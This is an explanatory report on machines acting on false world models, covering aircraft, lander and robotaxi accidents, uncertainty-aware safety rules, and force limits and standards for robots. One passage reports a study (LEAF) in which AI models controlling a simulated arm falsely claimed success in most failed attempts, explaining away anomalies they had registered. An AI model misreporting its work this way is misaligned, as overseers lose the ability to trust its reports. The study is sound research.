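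When the system first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle, the car was still about 50 metres away. The system's normal limits allowed braking of up to 7 m/s², increasing by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so it needed about 42 metres to stop. The car had already recorded the positions that showed her crossing.

By the last 1.2 seconds, the software's model was roughly right, and the fault lay in the braking rules. The software detected an object squarely in the car's path and registered an emergency. But Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had ruled out hard braking if it could only soften a crash rather than prevent it.

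The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to notice what the system missed, was looking at her phone until about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its category changes, and to let the car brake fully to reduce the force of a collision. The company sold its self-driving unit in 2021. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

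### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked but ran over her. The fullest public account is a January 2024 report that the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote for Cruise, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise paid for the report, so it is not an official investigation, but it strongly criticizes the company.

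The taxi stopped with a woman underneath it, but its software had registered a side collision. The software was designed to pull over out of traffic after a minor side collision, so the taxi drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph and dragging her along. She survived with serious injuries.

A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. The pull-over routine made sense for the collision as the software had modeled it, because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. The taxi had no driver or passenger. A human driver would have known that someone had been in front of the car moments earlier and was no longer in sight.

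California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. General Motors, which owned the company, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

### Newer cases

On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi made by Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, was driving in Las Vegas when a car approached slowly from a driveway. The robotaxi predicted that the car would pull out and adjusted its own path to suit. The car stopped instead. The robotaxi detected this and braked hard, but it was too close to avoid a collision. Nobody was hurt. The robotaxi's model had described the present correctly and was wrong only in its forecast. Zoox paused its driverless operations, changed the software and recalled 270 vehicles in May 2025.

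The largest open case concerns Full Self-Driving, Tesla's camera-based driver assistance system. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating it in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, the regulator moved to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars, the stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA is concerned that the function meant to detect poor camera visibility fails to do so or warns the driver too late. In crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

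If the regulator is right, the false belief is partly about the cameras. A washed-out image shows few objects, and software that assumes the image is good will treat the road as empty. The image contains evidence of the problem, such as low contrast, but that helps only if a program measures it and responds in time.

### How often the evidence was already on board

The table leaves out the Tesla investigation, which has not yet established what happened inside the software.

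| Case | Machine's model | What was so | Routine it followed | Contradicting data on board | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Nose too high | No danger of a stall | Push the nose down, repeatedly | Second angle sensor | Pilots, whose manuals or training had gaps |
| Schiaparelli | Below ground level | 3.7 km up | Release parachute, stop thrusters | Radar echoes, failed consistency check | Engineers before launch |
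| ispace lander | On the surface | About 5 km up | Descend slowly until touchdown | Altimeter | Engineers planning the new route |
| Uber car | Object standing still or keeping to its lane | Woman walking across | Keep driving | Her earlier positions | Operator |
| Cruise taxi | Something hit the side | Woman under the car | Pull over | Side camera | Nobody in the car |
| Zoox taxi | Other car will pull out | It stopped | Adjust path to suit | Sensor readings, but too late | Nobody in the car |

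In the first five rows, the machine had data on board that contradicted its model before it did most or all of the damage. The software didn't cross-check the data, discarded it or attributed the fault to the wrong component. This counts against the idea that such accidents usually happen because the sensors can't distinguish between two different worlds.

The proportion of accidents in which onboard data contradicted the model is probably misleading, because investigators work largely from what a machine recorded. When nothing on board contradicts the model, it is harder to establish that the model was false, and the case is less likely to have a detailed report. A contradiction is also much easier to spot after the accident. An investigator who knows that the left sensor was wrong can look straight at the right one, whereas a program has to decide which of hundreds of small disagreements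 matter.

Some of the evidence would have been hard to use in time. The Cruise taxi would have had to recognise a pair of legs at the edge of a wide-angle image within seconds. The conflict would have been easier to detect on the Lion Air plane, whose computers had two minutes of conflicting readings before MCAS acted and needed only to compare two numbers.

### What the rejected altimeter shows about consistency checks

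ispace's filter compared each reading with the software's own estimate and kept the estimate whenever the two were far apart. Suppose the estimate is 10 km, the reading jumps to 13 km, and the filter rejects any difference of more than 1 km. A little later the lander has descended by 500 metres. The estimate is now 9.5 km and the correct reading 12.5 km, so the difference is still 3 km and the filter rejects the reading again. A filter of this kind can't recover from an error in the estimate, because it excludes the only data that could correct it. The larger the error, the more firmly it does so.

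One way to choose between the altimeter and the software's estimate is to compare how often each is wrong. If, to use invented figures, altimeters of this type develop such a fault in one descent in 1,000, and the software's picture of the terrain is wrong by 3 km in one descent in 100, then a sudden difference of 3 km is ten times as likely to come from an error in that picture as from a faulty altimeter. The filter in effect treated the error in the picture as impossible, which left a faulty altimeter as the only explanation.

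A machine should not always rely on its sensors. MCAS relied on a sensor that was wrong. ispace's second lander had a real altimeter problem, which the first lander's filter was meant to guard against. Schiaparelli accepted a correct radar reading but crashed because it combined the reading with a wrong estimate of its orientation.

As with two range sensors that disagree, a failed check doesn't show which source is wrong, so the software needs a third piece of information. Tolker-Nielsen lists several that Schiaparelli could have used, including the time since entering the atmosphere and the fact that an altitude above the ground can't be negative. The radar could also have helped to work out which way was up. The inquiry board thought that a landing might still have been possible after the software mishandled the rotation sensor's flag.

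### Separate design faults or one general risk

Some engineers regard these crashes as ordinary design faults. Each can be fixed with standard engineering, without a theory about machines that can't distinguish the actual world from their model of it. The fixes are a second sensor for MCAS, a test for negative altitudes and a longer memory for moving objects.

KNKT's findings partly support this view. Engineers routinely use failure modes and effects analysis to work out what happens when each component fails. KNKT writes that this analysis could have identified MCAS's dependence on one sensor. Boeing did not have to apply it, because the company had rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major" and the analysis was compulsory only for the two more serious ratings. In choosing that rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. Its simulator tests also covered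 stabiliser movements of only 0.6 degrees, although the final version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at a time.

In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, Dekker and Woods argue that treating each accident separately is part of the problem. Designers fix each case with tools made for that case, and the next accident comes from a system nobody had listed as a risk. They call the dangerous machines strong because they have the authority to act by themselves, and silent because people can't easily see what they are doing or about to do. They also point out that analysts who find a way out after a crash have time and knowledge that the crew lacked. They propose that makers treat a powerful machine acting on a false model as a main failure mode from the start, in both risk analysis and testing, whatever the cause of the false model.

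The investigations give this argument some support, because they keep finding the same omission. Schiaparelli's engineers planned for a faulty radar and ispace's for a faulty altimeter, but neither team planned for a faulty estimate. Boeing and Uber relied on a person to catch the machine's errors, and gave that person too little help. Still, a handful of cases chosen because they ended in accidents can't show how common the omission is. Dekker and Woods mention further cases in share trading and medical infusion, but neither they nor those who see only separate faults give a rate.

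The two landers are the best argument against relying on separate fixes. After Schiaparelli, Tolker-Nielsen recommended that landing software check for altitudes that change too quickly. That is sound advice for a capsule whose altitude appears to drop from 3.7 km to below zero within a second. Six years later, ispace's lander had a similar filter, though there is no sign that the company took it from the European report. The filter worked as intended, but it rejected a correct reading at the edge of a crater, where the altitude really did change that fast.

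## Safety rules that allow for uncertainty

ispace's first Moon lander rejected a correct altimeter reading because its filter made no allowance for an error in the lander's own estimate. Designers can write such an allowance into a robot's safety rule. They can make the robot keep a larger distance from people, forbid movements whose probability of harm is too high, or require the robot to check a belief before acting on it.

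### Wider margins

Suppose the delivery robot must never come within 0.5 metres of a person. If *d* is the distance to the person, the safety margin is *h* = *d* − 0.5, and the robot is safe as long as *h* is not negative. A control barrier function is a quantity like *h* for which the robot always has a command that satisfies a condition on how fast the margin shrinks. In a simple version, the condition is

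$$\dot h \ge -k\,h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and *k* is a constant that the engineer chooses. The smaller the margin, the more slowly the robot may use up the rest of it. If the robot drives straight towards somebody standing still, $\dot h$ is minus its speed *v*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ *k*(*d* − 0.5). With *k* = 1 per second, the robot may drive at 1 m/s when it is 1.5 metres away and at 0.5 m/s when it is 1 metre away. At 0.5 metres it has to stand still. The software takes the command the robot would otherwise follow and replaces it with the nearest one that meets the condition.

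This works only if the software knows the true distance. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, added a term for perception errors up to a known size ε:

$$\dot h(\hat x, u) - (a + b\,\lVert u\rVert) \ge -k\,h(\hat x)$$

Here $\hat x$ is the estimated state and *u* the command, and both *a* and *b* are proportional to ε. The part with *b* grows with the size of the command, because a strong command can do more damage if its effect depends on a state that the robot has misjudged. In the corridor example, the effect of a speed command doesn't depend on the distance, so *b* is zero and the rule becomes

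$$v \le k\,(\hat d - 0.5 - \epsilon)$$

With ε = 0.3 metres, the permitted speed at an estimated 1.5 metres falls from 1 to 0.7 m/s, and the robot stops at an estimated 0.8 metres. Since the true distance is at least $\hat d - 0.3$, the original condition also holds for the true distance.

Dean and colleagues tested this on a simulated Segway, which had to keep its tilt within a safe range. They first shifted the measured tilt by a constant 0.2, in the simulator's units. The Segway left the safe range with the ordinary condition and stayed inside it with the robust one. The same happened when a program trained on 800 labelled camera images estimated the tilt and position. In that robust run the largest error was 0.201, just above the 0.2 the controller allowed for, so the theorem did not strictly cover it. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*,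 later applied the method to a physical Segway with a stereo camera.

### Errors larger than the bound

The robot in the corridor stops at an estimated 0.8 metres. If the estimate is 0.3 metres too long, the person is 0.5 metres away, as intended. If it is 0.5 metres too long, the person is 0.3 metres away, and if it is 0.8 metres too long, the robot touches them. The guarantee therefore holds only if the error never exceeds ε, a figure that usually comes from tests. Dean and colleagues point out that machine-learning research tends to report average errors, whereas their theorem requires a limit that holds in every state. A person detector with an average error of 5 centimetres could still be wrong by 2 metres in front of a mirror.

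If the robot fails to detect a person, its error can be larger than any useful bound. Suppose the nearest person on the robot's list is 10 metres away, but a nurse 1 metre away is crouching behind a linen trolley. The robot's estimate of the distance to the nearest person is then wrong by 9 metres. If the engineers set ε to 9 metres, the robot could move only when the nearest person on its list was more than 9.5 metres away, so it couldn't move in most of a hospital. The theorem also assumes that each sensor reading fits only one state of the world. The camera's view of the trolley is the same with or without the nurse, so the theorem doesn't apply here, whatever the value of ε.

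Even a moderate allowance for uncertainty can stop a robot from doing its job. Suppose a visitor 0.5 metres wide stands in the middle of a corridor 2.5 metres wide, leaving 1 metre on each side. If the safety rule requires a gap of 0.5 metres, a robot 0.5 metres wide can just pass along the wall. Adding an allowance of 0.3 metres raises the required gap to 0.8 metres, so the robot has to wait until the visitor moves.

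Larger allowances can also make the control worse. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) describes a similar method that guarantees safety for small errors. If the engineer makes the extra terms too large, tiny changes in the estimate cause drastic changes in the commands, and the method tolerates less error. Sometimes no command meets the condition. In such cases, engineers often let the software relax the condition at a high penalty, which keeps the robot running but gives up the guarantee.

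### A limit on probability

Perception software often supplies probabilities instead of a firm limit on its errors. A designer could then forbid any movement with more than a 1 percent chance of hitting a person. This rule limits the chance of harm, whereas a conformal threshold limits false alarms.

Permitting some such chance is better than the alternatives, for reasons that *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) gives in discussing moral rules that forbid an act whatever its benefits. A rule against every act that might be of the forbidden kind rules out nearly everything, because hardly any probability is exactly zero. Under such a rule, the delivery robot would never leave its charging station. A rule against only those acts that are certain to be of that kind almost never applies. The remaining option is to set a threshold somewhere between the two.

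Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a serious objection to thresholds. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* retells their example. Two skiers on separate slopes are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. Your morality permits you to kill a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing an innocent person, and you don't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing. For each skier, the chance of innocence is just below your threshold, so you may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above the threshold, so you may not shoot both.

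A robot repeats its actions far more often. Suppose it makes 100 independent movements, each with a 0.8 percent chance of hitting somebody. Every movement passes the 1 percent rule, but the chance of at least one collision is

$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{100} = 1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 0.55$$

The chance of at least one collision changes if the risks are not independent. In the extreme case, one hidden fault would cause either all 100 collisions or none, and that chance would be only 0.8 percent. The expected number of collisions is 0.8 whether or not the risks are independent.

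The rule also depends on what counts as one movement. A trip with a 5 percent risk breaks the rule, but if the software evaluates the same trip as ten stretches with a risk of about 0.5 percent each, every stretch passes. Similarly, in Jackson and Smith's example, a marksman who could hit both skiers with one bullet would be performing a single act with a risk above the threshold, so the rule would seem to permit killing them only with two bullets.

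### Ways to limit the total risk

The most direct response is to limit the total risk of a series of actions. To keep the total for 100 movements at 1 percent, each movement could have a risk of about 0.01 percent. The drawback is that the risk allowed for each movement shrinks as the series gets longer. For 200 deliveries a day over a year, the same 1 percent total would allow a risk of about one in 7 million per delivery.

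Huemer uses criminal trials to point out further problems with a risk budget. If the budget covers everybody's decisions, a jury needs stronger evidence because other juries have already taken risks. If each person has a separate budget, jurors who have served before may need stronger evidence than new ones. A robot with a daily budget would have the same problem. It might pass a patient at 9 a.m. and have to refuse at 4 p.m., although the danger to the patient is the same. This seems less objectionable for a hospital than for a court, because the hospital is responsible for the whole fleet and has good reason to limit the total risk each year. But somebody still has to decide how to share the budget among robots and when to reset it.

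Another reply limits the risk to each individual. Under a limit of 1 percent, the 100 movements are permissible together if each exposes a different patient to a 0.8 percent risk. Huemer objects that this rule ignores how many people are at risk. With a limit of 10 percent, it forbids a soldier to end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being innocent. But it permits the soldier to end the war by destroying one of ten cities, picked at random by a computer, because each innocent inhabitant faces only a 10 percent risk. Likewise, a robot with a limit of 1 percent could not pass one patient at a risk of 1.1 percent, but it could pass 200 patients at 0.9 percent each, injuring 1.8 of them on average.

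Tarsney prefers to judge each choice separately and to accept whatever the choices add up to. The marksman with one bullet still makes two choices, one about each skier, so the number of bullets no longer matters. Tarsney admits that this has a counterintuitive result. If the marksman could only shoot both skiers or neither, there would be just one choice, and the rule would forbid shooting. The marksman would be allowed to fire that bullet only if it was also possible to shoot the skiers one at a time. For a robot, the approach also does not reduce the 55 percent chance of a collision.

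Tarsney also tries to explain where a threshold could come from. The argument uses the weak principle that one should not choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness and more likely to reach some level. In the simplest cases, this rules out a risky act once the chance of breaking an absolute rule reaches one half. Tarsney concedes that one half is implausibly lax for a judge who might punish an innocent person, and says that stricter principles could be added. A threshold of one half would be just as lax for a robot near patients, and the argument gives no reason to choose 1 percent rather than 2 percent or 0.1 percent.

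Huemer recommends giving up absolute rules. If a harm that is sure to happen counts against an act with weight *W*, a probability *p* of that harm counts with weight *pW*. These weights add up, so 100 movements that each carry a 0.8 percent risk of collision count as 0.8 of a collision, however anyone divides the trip. But a large enough benefit can then justify any risk, and the hospital has to say how bad a collision is compared with a late delivery. At a risk of 0.8 percent, the robot should drive only if a collision is less than 125 times as bad as the delay that driving avoids. Many people would hesitate to write that number down, but any hospital that runs robots has already accepted some trade-off between collisions and delays, even if it uses the 1 percent rule.

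### Probabilities from a false model

All these rules require a probability of harm, which the robot calculates from its own world model. Let *M* be the statement that the model is correct in everything that matters to the next movement. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid M)\,P(M) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)$$

The robot normally calculates only $P(\text{harm} \mid M)$, the probability of harm if its model is correct. Suppose this is 0.2 percent, but the model is wrong in 2 percent of cases, and the chance of a collision in those cases is 30 percent. The actual risk is then 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 30, or about 0.8 percent, four times what the robot calculates. Even if the robot drove carefully enough around the people in its model to reduce the 0.2 percent to zero, a 0.6 percent risk would remain from the cases where the model is wrong.

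The robot may calculate that the risk to the nurse behind the trolley is almost zero. Driving past at full speed then satisfies the 1 percent rule, uses almost none of a risk budget and has almost no expected harm. All of these rules use the robot's own risk estimate, so they are least useful when its model is most wrong.

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* describes how people cope with complex situations by reducing their doubts to a probability, or even to a full belief. Robot software does something similar when it passes a planner a probability of 0.2 percent without any information about how well the model behind it has been tested. Engineers can add an allowance for model error, using figures from trials in which they know where everybody is. That makes the robot more careful on average, but it still needs new evidence to tell which trolley has somebody behind it.

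### Checking before acting

Several systems from 2026 make a robot collect evidence for a belief before relying on it. *I Won't Know Until I Try* (Yuan and Holladay, 2026) presents a planner for properties that a camera can't show, such as whether a drawer is locked. For each property, the planner stores whether the robot has tested it and whether the test came out positive. This lets the planner distinguish untested properties from false ones, whereas the closed-world assumption treats any missing entry as false. Actions that depend on a property require a positive result, so the planner schedules a test before them. The robot pushes an object to see if it moves, draws a line to see if a pen has ink, pulls a drawer to see if it is locked, or lifts a container to weigh it.

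In simulation, the robot completed 152 of 160 trials. A version that made a new plan from scratch after each surprise completed 145. Both versions made the same checks, so the difference reflects the benefit of reusing a plan, not of checking. The system also succeeded in all ten trials in which an object changed position halfway through, as if someone had moved it, and in all ten in which some grasps failed.

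The planner treats every test result as correct. On the physical robot, it records an object as immovable if the object doesn't move under a force of 10 newtons. If the object would have moved at 12 newtons, that record is false, and the planner will not repeat the test because it has marked the property as checked.

Xiao and colleagues' planner tests guesses about what is missing from the robot's model. It gives an action that relies on an unchecked guess ten times the penalty of an ordinary one, so it tends to check guesses early. In one demonstration, a humanoid robot had to set a microwave to defrost for 40 seconds without knowing what the "increase" button did. It guessed that each press added 10 seconds. After one press, the display showed that the button had added only 5, so the robot corrected its model and reached 40. Without the check, it would have pressed four times and set only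 20 seconds.

The researchers also ran five household tasks, three times each, on a wheeled robot with an arm. When it had to throw away a bowl with a blue floral pattern, it picked up one bowl, saw that it lacked the pattern, and tried another. To turn off the living-room light, it pressed one switch, went to check the light, and came back to press the other. The checks sometimes failed because the robot misread what it saw. For example, it could mistake a fish burger for a chicken burger if its gripper covered the label.

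A more basic limit is that the planner only forms hypotheses about things missing from its model if they are named in the instruction. The robot looks for a floral pattern because somebody asked for one. "Take these medicines to ward 3" contains nothing about a nurse behind a trolley, so the planner has no reason to form a hypothesis about one.

In *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists the assumptions behind an instruction and the evidence that would confirm them. For instance, someone who asks a robot to put out a fire with water assumes that the fire is not electrical. The system then compares the assumptions with the robot's world model, which can include data from smart devices and building sensors as well as the robot's own cameras. The researchers report that the system identified the mismatches correctly, but they tested it on only ten everyday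 cases.

### When a robot explains away the evidence

A check helps only if the robot draws the right conclusion from it. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this with general-purpose AI models that control a simulated robot arm. Each of the 40 tasks contains a hidden trap that defeats the obvious approach. In one, the arm has to put two cubes in a box with a transparent lid. Claude Opus 5.5 detected that the gripper had stopped early, attributed this to the floor of the box and released the cube. It later reported that the cubes were in place, but both were lying on the lid.

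On two tasks with hard-to-see failures, the models claimed success in 85 percent of failed attempts. In 69 percent of the false claims by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the model had registered something unusual but explained it as normal. Telling a model what to check for appears to help much more than a general instruction to check. Telling Opus 5.5 to verify every goal raised its success rate only from 0 to 13 percent, whereas telling it the hidden cause raised the rate to 88 percent.

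Xie and colleagues then wrote three rules into the prompt of another model, GPT-6.1-Sol. The model had to test physical assumptions with small, reversible movements before doing anything irreversible, recheck completed steps, and change something important after a failure. First-attempt success rose from 47.5 to 52.5 percent, which is six more successes in 120 trials and could be chance. Success within three attempts rose more convincingly, from 75 to 90 percent. The experiment doesn't show how much the small test movements contributed, because the model received all three rules together. A delivery robot also may not get a second attempt if it injures somebody on the first.

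### What caution costs

Suppose the hospital's robots make 200 trips a day and pass 20 trolleys on each. A rule to slow from 1 to 0.3 m/s for the two metres around every trolley adds 4.7 seconds each time, or about 5.2 hours of robot time a day. If one trolley in 500 has somebody behind it, eight of the 4,000 daily slowdowns protect someone and the rest are needless. That is 39 minutes of robot time for each person protected. A hospital might well accept this delay, but it would be less likely to accept robots that stopped at every trolley and blocked the corridor for beds.

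To avoid needless checks, a planner could check only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. If *p* is the probability that a belief is false, *q* the probability that the check reveals this, *H* the harm avoided and *c* the cost of checking, the condition is

$$p\,q\,H > c$$

This is sensible if *p* comes from trials. If the robot calculates *p* from a model that doesn't include a nurse hidden behind the trolley, *p* will be close to zero and the robot will never look there. Designers may therefore have to specify in advance some checks for certain kinds of places, and accept that most of these checks will find nothing.

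Checking can also take so long that the robot fails at its task. *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot that had to handle several cans to find an empty one and then move it. It chose the right can at step 370 and began the final lift at step 390, but reached its 400-step limit before moving the can. In Yuan and Holladay's harder sorting task, with five objects, successful trials took 508 seconds on average. The robot was moving through its actions for only 165 of those seconds and was planning for most of the rest.

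*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes a check that can block actions by programs that operate a computer. Before each action that changes something, the software uses a vision-language model to estimate whether the action should go ahead, and blocks it if the probability of "no" reaches a set threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more wrong actions but also more right ones.

Frequent needless stops can also lead designers to weaken a safety function, as Uber's engineers did when they delayed their test car's emergency braking.

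## Protection that does not depend on the robot's model

If a delivery robot is light, padded and slow enough, it can bump into a nurse it has not detected without injuring anyone. Its designers can also fence it off from people, or fit a stop button whose circuit bypasses the main software. These measures depend on fewer beliefs than a rule about people does, but they still rest on assumptions, such as those about the robot's load or who is inside the fence. Some machines are dangerous to stop, too. People still have to watch for what the robot has missed.

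### Force limits

*Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) explains that industrial safety standards offer a choice between preventing collisions and keeping their force and pressure below a limit for each part of the body. The second option, which permits contact, is called power and force limiting. The main standard is ISO 10218. The current edition of its second part (ISO, 2025) incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

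The limits come from measurements of when people start to feel pain, according to *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023). In the table reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023), the limit is 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14 kg suitcase, both for the chest and for the hands and fingers.

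To turn this into a speed limit, the specification treats the body part as a spring of stiffness *k* and assumes that it absorbs all the energy of the impact. A spring that pushes back with force *F* stores an energy of *F*²/2*k*. If $m_h$ is the mass of the body part and $m_r$ the moving mass of the robot, the condition is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 \le \frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_h m_r}{m_h + m_r}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v \le \frac{F}{\sqrt{k\mu}}$$

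For the chest, the specification gives a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a mass of 40 kg. For the hand, it gives 75 N/mm and 0.6 kg. With *F* at 140 N, the highest permitted speeds are:

| Contact | Moving mass 10 kg | Moving mass 100 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move back | 0.31 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Hand, free to move back | 0.68 m/s | 0.66 m/s |
| Hand pinned against a table | 0.16 m/s | 0.05 m/s |

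A free hand tolerates a faster robot because the hand is light and the robot pushes it aside. The 140 N limit applies to a trapped body part. The specification permits more force in a brief blow, so the real speed limits for the free chest and hand are higher than these.

It isn't always clear which limit applies. The paper *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), named after the specification, points out that one definition of trapping contact mentions only that the body part can't move, while another adds that the force lasts for an extended time. If a robot pins a hand and retracts within a fraction of a second, a designer could use either limit.

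Measured forces also vary from one contact to the next. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports an average of 98 N, which would have been about 117 N without the foam on the measuring device. The spread around the higher average was 53 N, so some contacts probably exceeded the 140 N limit, although the paper describes the result as safe under that limit.

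The contact limits in the 2025 standard are guidance, but the annex on separation distances is binding for anyone who claims to follow the standard. The standard covers only workplaces where the public has no regular access and everyone present is a working adult. It excludes healthcare, so a hospital that borrows the 140 N figure has no assurance that it suits a frail patient. The figures may also change, since DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists a project, begun in June 2025, to replace the thresholds in the 2016 specification.

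### Keeping people at a distance

Speed and separation monitoring is meant to prevent contact. As a person approaches, the robot slows down, then stops before they can reach it, so a sensor has to detect them.

The simplest sensor for enforcing a distance is a light curtain, a row of beams across an opening. The robot stops when anything interrupts a beam, so nothing has to classify the object as a person or a trolley. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, describe a Siemens test cell with such a curtain for a walking robot, the Unitree G1. The minimum distance from the curtain to the danger is

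$$S = KT + C$$

Here *K* is the person's assumed speed, 1.6 m/s for walking, and *T* is the time from the interruption until the robot stands still. *C* allows for how far a hand gets through before the curtain detects it. For a curtain that detects objects *d* millimetres thick, *C* is 8(*d* − 14) millimetres.

Ding and colleagues estimate the worst-case *T* at about 1.1 seconds. With a curtain that detects objects 30 mm thick, *S* would be 1.76 + 0.13, or about 1.9 metres, in a workspace of only 3 by 1.5 metres. The robot can also walk towards the curtain, so they had to restrict its route and speed.

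A hospital corridor has no fixed boundary where a light curtain could go, so the robot has to detect people with its own sensors. If a nurse is behind a linen trolley, the sensors can't detect the nurse, and separation monitoring gives no protection. A force limit would still work if the robot touched the nurse.

Fences protect people without having to detect them, but companies want to remove them because they take up space. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes adding a separate safety computer to the company's walking warehouse robot, Digit. The computer steps in if the main software makes a bad decision, but the company considered even this insufficient and kept its robots behind barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the new Digit 5 is designed to work without barriers, by detecting people nearby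 and stopping or sitting down to avoid a collision. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive explains that such a robot first has to recognise a human, "not a stone pillar", so removing the fence makes safety depend on the robot's beliefs about people again.

### What physical measures still assume

The speed at which a robot can move without exceeding a force limit depends on its moving mass. Suppose an arm with a moving mass of 10 kg picks up a 10 kg load, but nobody updates the payload setting. The software still permits 0.31 m/s near someone's chest, and the contact force comes to about 180 N instead of 140 N. ISO has separate requirements for the payload setting and for the setting that defines the position of the tool's tip. The tool's shape also matters, because a scalpel can injure someone at a force that would be harmless from a padded surface.

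Contact stops compare the measured force with the force the robot's model predicts. If the model predicts a large force from a heavy load, the robot may mistake the force of contact with a person's arm for part of the load.

A fence protects only people outside it. If a colleague wrongly believes the cell is empty and restarts the robot after closing the gate, the fence keeps a technician who is still inside from getting out. The standard therefore includes measures against trapping people inside and against unexpected restarts.

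Separate stop circuits rely on few assumptions and can be extremely reliable. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design in which an emergency-stop button signals a safety controller, which uses two switches to cut the power. Its calculated rate of dangerous failures is 7.35 per billion hours, or about one every 136 million hours. That rate covers component failures but not the chance that nobody presses the button because nobody has noticed the danger.

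### Machines that are too heavy or fast

Force limits work for only a narrow range of machines, and cars are far outside it. In the specification's model, a 1,500 kg car travelling at 20 m/s delivers about 7,800 joules to a chest that is free to move, roughly 20,000 times the 0.39 joules that the 140 N limit allows. Padding can't make up that difference, so drivers and self-driving software have to avoid the collision.

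A load also makes a robot harder to stop. A 100 kg robot braking with a force of 200 N stops from 1 m/s in 25 cm. If somebody attaches a trolley that brings the total mass to 300 kg, the same braking force takes 75 cm to stop it. A robot whose model leaves out the trolley will start braking half a metre too late, even when it has detected the person ahead.

### When stopping is dangerous

Engineers usually give a machine a safe state, a condition it falls back to when something is wrong. For most robots, this means standing still with the power off, which can still cause harm. An arm that has pinned somebody's hand may hold it there when the brakes lock, and a delivery robot that stops in a doorway can block a patient's bed. A robotaxi that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going.

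Cutting power is the usual way to make a machine safe, but it makes a walking robot fall. The robot's safe state is to stand upright under active control, which depends on working software. Ding and colleagues call this problem the fail-passive gap. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes how Digit's emergency stop keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over.

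A walking robot takes time to stop in mid-step because it first has to put its foot down, and braking too hard can tip it over. In the Siemens cell, the robot took 0.3 to 1 second to stop after receiving the command. Ding and colleagues also interrupted its communications in four ways, three times each, and it came to a stable standstill every time. These twelve successes are encouraging, but they are too few to rule out a fall in about one stop in five.

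Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a network to predict whether a G1 could stop safely from its current state. To stop the robot, a controller moves it into a standard standing posture. The controller has no information about nearby objects, so in most of the unsafe stops in their task, the robot's upper body hit something while its feet stayed firmly on the ground. In a test on five recorded runs of the physical robot, the network flagged 94.1 percent of the unsafe states but also gave false warnings in 30.0 percent of the safe ones.

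The network also learned from a model of the floor. In simulations with more friction than usual, the robot could trip over its own feet as it stopped, and the network recognised only 74.7 percent of unsafe states, down from 88.8 percent.

Sun and colleagues argue that their method meets SIL 2, a level on an industrial scale that limits how often a safety function may fail, because one setting recognised over 99 percent of unsafe states in simulation. That setting also flagged 38 percent of safe states as unsafe. Five months later, Ding and colleagues, who include three of the same Siemens researchers, wrote that a learned monitor can't by itself supply the evidence needed for certification. Their view is more convincing because certification requires a rate of dangerous failures per hour, which the percentage of correctly classified states doesn't measure.

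### Standards for walking robots in 2026

No published international standard covers industrial robots that have to balance. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, doesn't apply to industry.

A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It is now a committee draft, and ISO has opened a consultation on it. It covers the robots themselves, and a second part will cover installing them in a workplace. According to Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, work started in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests it will finish in 2028. The draft applies only to workplaces closed to the public, so it won't cover walking robots on hospital wards.

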